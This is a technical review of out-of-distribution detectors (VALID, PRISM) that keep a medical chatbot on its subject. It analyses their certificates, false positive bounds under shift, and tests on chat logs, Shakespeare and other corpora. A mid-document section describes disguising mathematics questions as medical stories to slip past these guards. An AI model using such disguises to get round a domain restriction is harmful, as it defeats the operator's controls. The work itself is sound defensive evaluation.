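VALID's output bound, 2^(kN) × T × G(y), applies to every string, so an operator can compute it for a speech from *King Lear* as easily as for a tax answer. The domain certificate is the largest of these bounds over a dataset, so adding the speech to the dataset can raise the certificate.

The output bound also makes no assumption about ID text. If the guide gives a new kind of medical answer a low probability, the bound on that answer is tight, although the operator wants it to be loose. This happened when Emde and colleagues tried their medical guide on exam questions. VALID rejected many correct answers, although every certificate still held.

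The conformal limit behaves differently because its proof involves only ID text. It still holds when the OOD text changes, but a change in the ID text can invalidate it. None of the guarantees covers the true positive rate (TPR), so an operator has to measure the TPR again after any move.

### New OOD text: conversations with other chatbots

Emde and colleagues tested their medical guide on general-knowledge answers, and Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on general conversations and mathematics. Neither group reports testing a medical guide on Shakespeare's plays.

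VALID would probably reject the plays easily, because large language models predict their text well. Suppose the general model L gives each token of a famous speech a probability of 0.9 when a user asks for it, and the medical guide gives each token 0.001. The log-ratio is then 9.8 bits per token, far above the threshold of 5.35 that worked best on medical answers, so VALID rejects the speech. At that threshold, the bound on a 100-token speech is about 10⁻¹³⁹. SCOPE's gate for film reviews likewise rejected every text from a distant translation corpus.

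The closest published test of a frozen medical guide uses two collections of real conversations. LMSYS-Chat has a million conversations with 25 language models, and WildChat has conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues removed the medical conversations and sampled 1,000 of the rest from each collection. The table compares the results with the AUROC on their main test, where the OOD text came from sources also used to train PRISM's guides.

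| Guide | AUROC, main test | AUROC, LMSYS-Chat | AUROC, WildChat | F1, LMSYS-Chat | F1, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.286 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| VALID, 20,000 medical pairs | 0.995 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.918 | 0.953 |
| VALID, 200,000 medical pairs | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.916 | 0.968 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
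| PRISM, NPO | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| PRISM, DPO | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| PRISM, binary classification | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

PRISM's guides lost at most 0.007 in AUROC, so they did not depend on having seen these collections. VALID's guides lost about 0.02 on LMSYS-Chat and almost nothing on WildChat. The larger VALID guide had an F1 of 0.916 on LMSYS-Chat. If the medical answers and the threshold were the same as in the main test, it caught about 87% of the LMSYS-Chat conversations, compared with 92% of the OOD replies in the main test.

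The gap between these collections and the training data, which Zhang and colleagues describe as substantial, is much smaller than the gap between medical abstracts and Shakespeare. ShareGPT, one of PRISM's three OOD training sources, also consists of conversations between users and ChatGPT, so the two test collections are new samples of a kind of text PRISM was trained on.

The methods differ more in their domain certificates. On LMSYS-Chat, VALID had to reject more than half of the medical answers to give any meaningful certificate. Only gradient ascent and binary classification gave one with a false positive rate (FPR) below 20%. Gradient ascent had the tightest bounds at FPRs above 5%. Below 5%, only binary classification gave a meaningful certificate.

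VALID fails this test despite an AUROC of 0.970 because a single reply can set the threshold for a domain certificate. In another of the group's tests, VALID rejected 17% of medical answers at k = 3.6, so an FPR above 50% requires k below 3.6. At ε = 1, the guide must therefore have assigned at least one LMSYS-Chat reply an average token probability above 0.08. The cause could be a medical conversation that the filter missed or a stock phrase that also occurs in medical answers.

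### A separate threshold for each test

A test of a frozen detector should keep its threshold fixed. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed the threshold k on validation data, but their appendix lists a different k for each test of the same VALID guide.

| Test | k | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the datasets (main test) | 4.8 | 0.027 |
| Replies written by L | 3.7 | 0.094 |
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 0.064 |
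| Mathematics in medical stories | 3.6 | 0.171 |

The captions for the two mathematics tests state that k maximises Youden's J, but not on which data. The data probably included mathematics, because the threshold for the Llama guide without fine-tuning rejected everything. That is the best choice only if mathematics scores as less foreign than medicine.

These results therefore show how well a guide can separate two kinds of text with a threshold fitted to that pair. A detector with a frozen threshold would do equally well at best. With k left at 4.8, VALID would have wrongly rejected fewer medical answers in the mathematics test, but it would have caught no more than the 94.3% of mathematics texts it caught at 4.3. PRISM's thresholds also changed between tests. Its threshold for gradient ascent was 149.2 on plain mathematics and 98.5 on mathematics in medical stories. The AUROC doesn't depend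 on k, so it is safer to compare across these tests.

### How far the false positive rate can rise

When the ID text changes, the total variation distance gives a limit on the damage. Let P be the old distribution of ID text and Q the new one. The distance between them is

d = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets of texts A

Fix a detector and let R be the set of texts it rejects. Its old FPR is P(R) and its new FPR is Q(R). Since R is one of the sets that A can be, Q(R) − P(R) is at most d, so

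new FPR ≤ old FPR + d

Conformal calibration keeps the old FPR, averaged over calibration sets, at or below a limit α. Averaging both sides of the inequality gives a new limit of α + d. Bista and colleagues state this bound for their email classifiers.

Suppose 90% of a medical chatbot's answers concern adults and 10% concern children, and the detector wrongly rejects 3% of the first group and 23% of the second. Its overall FPR is 5%. A children's hospital then joins the service and the mix changes to half and half, while the answers within each group stay the same. The distance d is 0.4 because the share of answers about children rises from 10% to 50%. The bound allows an FPR of up to 45%, but the actual FPR is 13%.

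For two distant corpora, the bound is uninformative. The distance d also equals one minus the overlap, where the overlap is the sum over all texts of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x). Almost no text is both a plausible medical answer and a plausible passage from a play, so the overlap is close to zero, d is close to 1, and the bound holds even if the detector rejects everything.

A good detector would reject nearly everything in this case. If the hospital decided that its chatbot should also discuss Shakespeare, a detector that flags 99% of Shakespeare would have an FPR of 99% on the newly permitted text. The better a detector recognises distant text, the closer it comes to the worst case that the bound allows.

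The bound can also be nearly uninformative even when the FPR stays close to its limit. With equal numbers of texts from two sources, the best possible classifier identifies the source with accuracy (1 + d)/2, where d is the distance between the sources. Bista and colleagues trained a simple classifier that identified an email's source from its text with 97.7% accuracy. Their test covered several sources and included phishing, but the same accuracy on two balanced sources of legitimate email would imply a distance of at least 0.954. When they moved detectors between two such sources, the measured FPRs stayed within about one percentage point of the limit.

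Applying the same argument to scores instead of texts can tighten the bound. The distance between two corpora's score distributions is never larger than the distance between their text distributions, and it can be small even when the corpora have no texts in common. But the operator needs a sample of new in-distribution texts to estimate the score distance, and could use that sample to recalibrate the detector instead.

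### What reweighting needs

For a lasting shift, Bista and colleagues recommend weighted, stratified or adaptive conformal methods. The weighted version gives each calibration text x the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

so that texts more common in the new distribution count for more. The p-value for a new text x becomes

p(x) = [w(x) + total weight of calibration texts that score at least as high as x] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration texts]

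With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. In the hospital example, an answer about a child gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and an answer about an adult gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted threshold then limits the FPR for the new mix, even though every calibration text came from the old mix.

This repair requires the weights Q(x)/P(x), which an operator rarely knows but can estimate by training a classifier to distinguish old ID texts from new ones. The limit then holds only as far as the estimate is accurate. The new texts must also be ID. If the operator takes them from live traffic, the sample will include some of the OOD requests that the detector should catch, and the operator will compute the weights as if those requests were ID.

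Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size of the calibration data, commonly measured as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the hospital example, the 100 answers about children carry half of the total weight, so the 1,000 calibration answers are worth about 360 unweighted ones.

Finally, the old texts must cover the new distribution. We can't learn how the detector would score a Shakespeare play by reweighting medical answers. The calibration answers would have weights close to zero and the new passage a very large one, so the passage's p-value would be close to 1 and the detector would accept it. The limit on false positives would hold, but only because the detector no longer rejected anything from the new corpus. It is better to collect new ID texts in this case, and 99 are enough for a limit of 1%.

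### Replies written by the model

In-distribution text can change even when its subject stays the same. VALID and PRISM check replies that L writes, but most of their reported tests use replies from datasets. Zhang and colleagues repeated their main test with the same prompts and L's own replies.

| Guide | FPR, dataset replies | FPR, L's replies | TPR, dataset replies | TPR, L's replies | AUROC, L's replies |
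|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, 20,000 medical pairs | 0.041 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.914 | 0.964 |
| VALID, 200,000 medical pairs | 0.027 | 0.094 | 0.924 | 0.905 | 0.959 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.968 | 0.976 | 0.993 |
| PRISM, NPO | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.980 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| PRISM, DPO | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.984 |
| PRISM, binary classification | 0.001 | 0.086 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.983 |

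The larger VALID guide's FPR more than tripled, but its threshold also fell from 4.8 to 3.7, and a lower threshold rejects more text. The mathematics tests can separate the effect of the threshold from that of the change in text, if they used the same medical answers as the main test. On those answers, the FPR was 6.4% at k = 4.3 and 17.1% at k = 3.6, so it would be about 15% at k = 3.7. On L's replies, the FPR at k = 3.7 was only 9.4%. At an equal threshold, VALID would therefore reject fewer of L's medical replies than of the dataset's medical answers. That would make sense if Zhang and colleagues used the guide that Emde and colleagues had also trained on L's replies.

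Separation still got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.990 to 0.959. L's OOD replies were apparently harder to detect than the dataset's, and the best compromise was a lower threshold with more false positives.

Binary classification produced 86 false positives per 1,000 medical replies, up from one. The training data may explain the increase. The classifier's medical examples came from PubMedQA, whose written answers are taken from research papers, while about two thirds of its OOD examples were chatbot replies, some from a Llama model closely related to L. The classifier could therefore learn to treat a chatbot's style as a sign of OOD text, and L's medical replies have that style. Adding L's medical replies to the ID training data would test this explanation.

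Gradient ascent was the best guide on L's replies, with fewer than half as many false positives as binary classification and almost the same TPR. An operator choosing a guide from the results on dataset replies would have picked binary classification instead.

### False positive limits on other corpora

In the email study, Bista and colleagues directly tested a conformal limit of 1% under changed ID text. They calibrated each classifier on legitimate email from one source and tested it on legitimate email from another. The two sources were email from the company Enron and the public SpamAssassin collection.

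| Classifier | Calibration source | Test source | FPR | FPR with matching calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | Enron | SpamAssassin | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enron | SpamAssassin | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SpamAssassin | Enron | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | Enron | SpamAssassin | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | SpamAssassin | Enron | 1.7% | 0.1% |

BERT wrongly flagged about 17 of the 801 SpamAssassin emails when calibrated on Enron and about 9 when calibrated on SpamAssassin. Claude's rates did not change, probably because it returned only 11 different scores and both sources led to the same cut-off. For GPT-4o, the two sources led to neighbouring cut-offs. The looser one rejected 0.8% of SpamAssassin email and 1.7% of Enron email. These failures are small, but both sources contain ordinary email, so they are weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a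 distant corpus.

Larger changes of task produced larger failures. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) studied linear classifiers that use a language model's hidden vector to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Unlike in OOD detection, a false positive is a wrong answer that the classifier accepts as correct, so the calibration uses wrong answers instead of ID text.

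The group used seven question sets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They trained and calibrated on six with a limit of 30%, then tested on the seventh. Recall is the share of correct answers that the classifier accepts.

| Threshold | Mean FPR | 80th percentile of FPR | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, multi-task version | 9% | 23% | 24% |

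With ordinary conformal calibration, the mean FPR was within the limit, but about a fifth of the results had an FPR of 47% or higher. An operator moving to one new task can't rely on a mean over seven. The multi-task version sets a stricter threshold to allow for differences between tasks. This kept the 80th percentile of the FPR below 30%, but also meant accepting only a quarter of the correct answers.

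Azizian and colleagues trace the problem to the score itself. The direction in the hidden space that separates right answers from wrong ones differs between tasks, and for most pairs of tasks the cosine similarity was below 0.5 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). Hidden vectors from different tasks also form separate clusters. A new threshold can correct a score that is uniformly too high or too low on a new task, but not one that ranks the texts badly. OOD detectors with a linear score on hidden vectors could have the same weakness. SCOPE's distance score already rejected every paraphrased banking request.

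The multi-task version needs examples of how tasks differ. To get enough tasks, Azizian and colleagues divided their question sets into random groups of 1,000. Groups from the same set differ only by chance, so they add little information about how a new set would behave.

In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues sample calibration and test texts from the same dataset, so those results don't measure the effect of changed ID text. To make calibration more representative, they collected more than 113,000 human-written texts from 15 domains, including news, reviews and medical dialogue. A broad calibration set makes an unfamiliar kind of text less likely, but the FPR limit applies only to the average over the mixture. If the 15 domains were equally common, a detector could reject 75% of the texts from one domain and none from the other 14 and still have an FPR of 5%.

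### Rebuilding for Shakespeare and newsgroups

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in two further domains and built a new system for each. For Shakespeare's plays, they fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as L and trained a new guide from scratch on the plays. The OOD texts came from film reviews, the inference dataset RTE and an old Bible. For news about computer science, they fine-tuned another copy of Gemma 2 on the computing groups of 20 Newsgroups and trained a 109-million-parameter guide on the same posts. The OOD texts were posts from the other newsgroups and all those from the Shakespeare test.

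The researchers also removed some accidental clues. They changed the plays' long runs of line breaks and speakers' names in capitals, which would have made the plays easy to recognise, and used a Llama model to strip email addresses and stray symbols from the newsgroup posts. Every text had 256 tokens, with the first 128 used as the prompt and the other 128 judged as the reply. The tests therefore measure whether VALID rejects the second half of a film review when L is given the first half, but not how well it resists a user who tries to make a Shakespeare chatbot write a film review.

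VALID separated ID from OOD replies well in both domains. The best detection threshold gave a constriction ratio of about 10⁶⁰ in the newsgroup test, compared with 10¹⁹ for medical answers. Over 128 tokens, the newsgroup ratio is equivalent to a margin of about 1.6 bits per token. The medical ratio gives the same margin for a 40-token reply and a larger one for shorter replies, and most medical OOD replies were shorter than 40 tokens. The rebuilt newsgroup system was therefore no more selective per token than the medical one.

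Zhang and colleagues repeated the Shakespeare test with PRISM. The last column again gives the median constriction ratio as a logarithm.

| Guide | FPR | TPR | F1 | Log of median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 0.014 | 0.952 | 0.968 | 206 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 14,062 |
| PRISM, NPO | 0.007 | 0.966 | 0.979 | 43 |
| PRISM, DPO | 0.021 | 0.945 | 0.961 | 38 |
| PRISM, binary classification | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2,079 |

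The paper presents this table as evidence of transferability and calls the move from medical facts to drama a significant distribution shift. It does not state whether new guides were trained, but it says the experiment followed VALID's protocol, which trains a guide on the plays. The results would also be hard to explain without retraining, because a medical guide would have had to accept every passage of Shakespeare and reject every film review, although reviews are closer to the modern English it learned from. The guides were almost certainly retrained, so the table shows that the method works in a second domain, but not that a detector trained in one domain works in another.

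The test was also small, since all the published rates correspond to whole numbers of mistakes among about 145 texts of each kind. VALID wrongly rejected two passages of Shakespeare and the two best versions of PRISM rejected none, but that difference could easily be chance. Even with no mistakes in 145 texts, the true FPR could be as high as 2%. VALID also missed seven OOD texts, while binary classification missed none and gradient ascent missed one, which is better evidence of a difference.

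PRISM also needs OOD examples for training, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which ones they used with Shakespeare. If the examples came from the same film reviews and Bible as the test texts, PRISM had an advantage over VALID. Zhang and colleagues report a single TPR for all OOD sources combined, so VALID's seven misses could all be passages from the Bible, the source closest to Shakespeare's language.

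## Texts that share the style but not the subject

A detector that accepts Shakespeare's plays and rejects film reviews may recognise the plays by their subjects, but it could also rely on their style, length or traces of their source, such as the speakers' names. The medical tests are ambiguous in the same way, because the medical answers come from research papers, while the OOD replies that Zhang and colleagues used come from Wikipedia articles and chatbots. A guide model could separate these sets well while learning little about medicine.

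### Why a large shift is an easy test

A detector can combine several weak cues into a stronger one. Suppose it measures four cues: subject, style, length and source. Each measurement follows a bell curve, the four are independent, and OOD texts score one standard deviation higher on average on each cue that changes. Any one of these changes alone would give an AUROC of 0.76. The table compares a detector that adds up all four measurements with one that ignores the subject.

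| Detector | AUROC, all four cues change | AUROC, only the subject changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all four cues | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Ignores the subject | 0.89 | 0.50 |

A test with a large shift barely distinguishes the two detectors, even though the second does no better than chance on a tax answer that matches medical answers in style, length and source. Cues overlap in real text, so when a detector ignores one of them, its performance may drop even less in a large-shift test than it does here.

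The likelihood ratio is also more sensitive to style than to meaning because it averages over tokens. If a change of style halves the guide's probability for every token and leaves the general model L's probabilities unchanged, the score rises by one bit per token, whatever the text's length. A change of meaning may involve only one word. If the guide gives the right word a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.001, the wrong word adds 9 bits to the log-ratio, but only 0.22 bits per token in a 40-token reply. A change of subject falls in between, since it replaces most of the nouns and verbs but few words like "the" and "of".

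### Mathematics in medical stories

To test a change of subject that keeps the medical vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 write 100 mathematics questions disguised as medical stories, such as a dosage calculation presented as a clinical case. The F1 of the guide that rejected everything implies that they compared these with about 1,000 medical texts. The last column gives the AUROC from their test with undisguised mathematics.

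| Guide | FPR | TPR | F1 | AUROC, stories | AUROC, plain mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without fine-tuning | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| VALID, 20,000 medical pairs | 0.283 | 0.88 | 0.374 | 0.876 | 0.988 |
| VALID, 200,000 medical pairs | 0.171 | 0.86 | 0.482 | 0.914 | 0.982 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.006 | 1.00 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PRISM, NPO | 0.025 | 0.99 | 0.884 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
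| PRISM, DPO | 0.043 | 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| PRISM, binary classification | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For gradient ascent, the PRISM paper reports an FPR of 0.06, which is inconsistent with the other figures. With all 100 stories caught, an F1 of 0.971 means six false positives, or an FPR of about 0.006.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stories "easily tricked" VALID, but the F1 scores make the effect look larger than it is. For the larger VALID guide, F1 fell from 0.937 on plain mathematics to 0.482 on the stories, mostly because the story test had 100 OOD texts instead of 900. With 900 stories and the same two rates, F1 would have been about 0.84.

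The disguise still made the mathematics harder to detect. VALID caught 86% of the stories at a threshold of k = 3.6. It caught 94.3% of the plain mathematics at k = 4.3, and would have caught at least as much at the stricter 3.6. The difference of at least eight points is probably not chance, although 100 stories are too few to measure it precisely. More medical training data didn't help, as the AUROC was 0.914 with both 5,000 and 200,000 pairs.

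The certificates worsened more than detection did. VALID had to reject at least 30% of the medical answers before it could give any domain certificate below 1 for the 100 stories. Gradient ascent and binary classification both reached certificates of 10⁻²⁰ with almost no false positives.

Binary classification's perfect score doesn't establish that the guide recognises mathematics in any setting, because the stories also differ from PubMedQA's answers in author and genre. A Llama model wrote the stories, and a story about a patient doesn't read like the conclusion of a research paper. Authorship alone can't explain the result, because the same classifier rejected only 8.6% of the medical replies that L, also a Llama model, wrote in another test. But those replies answered research questions, so they may have read more like research conclusions than the stories did. A useful control would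 be 100 patient stories by the same model with no mathematics in them. If the classifier rejected those too, it would be reacting to the genre.

Operators could also disagree about whether these texts are OOD. A nurse who asks a medical chatbot how many millilitres to give a 20-kilogram child is asking a mathematics question in a medical setting, and most operators would want the chatbot to answer. For them, some of VALID's 14 misses would be correct decisions and some of the classifier's 100 detections would be false positives.

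### False medical answers

Another test by Zhang and colleagues keeps the subject medical but varies whether the text is true. They inverted the correct answers in PubMedQA and had Llama 3 write a convincing explanation for each wrong one. The guide was supposed to reject these explanations. The last column gives the median constriction ratio, which is probably a logarithm, as it is in the paper's main test.

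| Guide | F1 | AUROC | Log of median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.724 | 0.841 | 2.4 |
| VALID, 20,000 medical pairs | 0.585 | 0.737 | 0.05 |
| VALID, 200,000 medical pairs | 0.637 | 0.801 | 2.1 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.719 | 0.835 | 4.3 |
| PRISM, NPO | 0.703 | 0.852 | 3.9 |
| PRISM, DPO | 0.717 | 0.860 | 6.0 |
| PRISM, binary classification | 0.799 | 0.924 | 6.1 |

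Every trained guide did much worse here than on the main test, where all had an AUROC of at least 0.990. If the true and false answers were equal in number, rejecting everything would give an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than either VALID guide achieved. The bounds were also far weaker, with the logarithm of the median ratio for gradient ascent falling from 14,997 on the main test to 4.3 here. For the smaller VALID guide it was barely above zero, so the detector rejected only slightly more than half of the false answers.

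Zhang and colleagues suggest that VALID did worse than the untuned Llama model because a guide trained from scratch on limited data learns too little about meaning and facts. They also suggest that gradient ascent may have damaged the guide's factual reasoning, but their evidence is an AUROC difference of 0.006, which could easily be sampling error.

Fact-checking probably doesn't explain the higher scores. None of the guides was trained on answers labelled true or false, and none receives the question or the research abstract as input. L, which has eight times as many parameters as the PRISM guides, gave the right short answer to only 72.5% of PubMedQA's questions. Yet a classifier trained only to separate medical answers from general replies reached an AUROC of 0.924.

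The guides may instead have detected who wrote the text. If the true answers came from the dataset, they were written by people, while Llama 3 wrote the false ones. PRISM's classifier had also trained on Llama replies labelled as OOD. Authorship could affect the likelihood ratio too, because L tends to give high probabilities to text that it or a closely related model wrote. That might explain why the untuned Llama guide scored 0.841 here and 0.286 on the main test. However, it scored 0.060 on the medical stories, which Llama 3 also wrote.

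The paper doesn't give the source of the true answers. A fairer test would have Llama 3 write an explanation for the correct answer as well as the inverted one, so that both groups came from the same model.

Whether false medical text counts as OOD depends on what the operator wants the detector to do. Under the definition used here, a false answer to a medical question is still medical text, so a detector that restricts the subject should accept it. Emde and colleagues similarly expect VALID to "shush" a model on unwanted subjects but probably not to align it. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, include misleading medical replies among those a guide should reject.

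VALID's theorem allows either choice, because the operator can put any replies in the forbidden set F, including dangerous medical advice. But "Yes, it reduced mortality" may be correct for one drug and wrong for another, and the guide doesn't take the question as input. An operator who wants to block false answers therefore needs a separate check that uses both the question and evidence.

### An old Bible beside Shakespeare

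The Shakespeare test by Emde and colleagues includes an old Bible whose language is close to that of the plays. A guide that had learned mainly to recognise archaic English should accept more Bible passages than film reviews.

Their summary figures combine the Bible with the modern texts, so they can't confirm or rule this out. With the threshold set to reject 10% of the Shakespeare passages, 95% of the combined OOD texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. If a quarter of those texts came from the Bible, then at least 80% of the Bible passages met that limit. But the limit is very easy to meet with 128 tokens, because it requires only that 2ᵏ times the guide's average token probability stay below about 0.84.

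When Zhang and colleagues repeated this test, VALID missed seven of the roughly 145 OOD texts, which leaves similar room for doubt. If a quarter of those texts were from the Bible and all seven misses were among them, VALID caught only about 80% of the Bible passages but every modern text.

Separate scores for the Bible would still be hard to interpret, because the cleaned plays keep the speakers' names and a guide could use those names to recognise a play.

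The Bible is also one of the best-known texts in English, and L has probably memorised much of it. Suppose the guide gives each token of a verse a probability of 0.05, and L gives each token 0.9 because it has memorised the verse. The log-ratio is then 4.2 bits per token. For an obscure text in the same style, with the same probability under the guide, L might give each token 0.2, for a log-ratio of 2 bits per token. VALID might therefore reject the famous verse and accept the obscure text, even though the guide scores them as equally close to Shakespeare. A little-known play from the same period would be a harder test, because it would share the format of Shakespeare's plays as well as their language.

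### Crossing subject and style

To tell the cues apart, a researcher has to change one while holding the others fixed. *Decoding Trust*, a test from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, does this for style. It applies ten transformations to film-review sentences from the Sentiment Treebank. Some alter individual words, such as by adding misspellings or Shakespearean forms like "doth". Others rewrite the whole sentence as a tweet, a poem, a Bible verse or a passage in Shakespeare's style. The test measures whether a language model still processes the altered sentences correctly, but the same sentences could show whether an OOD detector mistakes a change of style for a change of subject.

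SCOPE's distance score does seem to make that mistake, since it rejected every paraphrased banking request but only 18% of the requests of new types.

A fuller test would cross two subjects with two styles. For a medical chatbot, it could work as follows:

1. Collect 400 medical answers and 400 tax answers of similar length.
2. Have one language model rewrite each answer twice, once in plain modern prose and once in Shakespearean style. Rewriting the modern versions as well gives all four groups the same author.
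3. Check by hand that the rewrites keep their meaning, and discard answers until the four groups have the same distribution of lengths.
4. Set the threshold on separate medical answers in modern prose, rewritten by the same model, so that the detector rejects 5% of them. Keep this threshold for all four groups.

The table shows invented results for a detector that relies heavily on style.

| Share rejected | Modern prose | Shakespearean style |
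|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 5% | 70% |
| Tax answers | 40% | 99% |

A test with a large shift would include only medical answers in modern prose, of which the detector rejects 5%, and tax answers in Shakespearean style, of which it rejects 99%. The detector would look excellent on that test, but it misses 60% of tax answers in modern prose and rejects 70% of medical answers in Shakespearean style because of their style. Changing the subject from medicine to tax raises the rejection rate by 35 points in modern prose and 29 points in Shakespearean style. Changing the style from modern to Shakespearean raises it by 65 points for medical answers and 59 points for tax answers.

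Rejection rates can't go above 100%, so they understate the effect of a second change when the first has already caused most texts to fail. The researcher should also compare average scores. With 400 answers in each group, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five points.

For detectors that use L's probability, each prompt should specify the style of the reply. If the prompt is an ordinary question, both L and the guide will give a reply in Elizabethan verse a very low probability, and the ratio could move in either direction. L's low probability could then hide how the style affects the guide's probability.

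The same design could help explain PRISM's results if it compared medical answers written as research conclusions with medical answers written as chatbot replies. If the binary classifier rejected many of the chatbot-style answers but few of the research-style ones, its near-perfect scores on the main test would be due in good part to how PubMedQA's answers are written. Repeating the rewrites with a model from another family would then show whether the classifier had learned chatbot style in general or only the style of Llama models.
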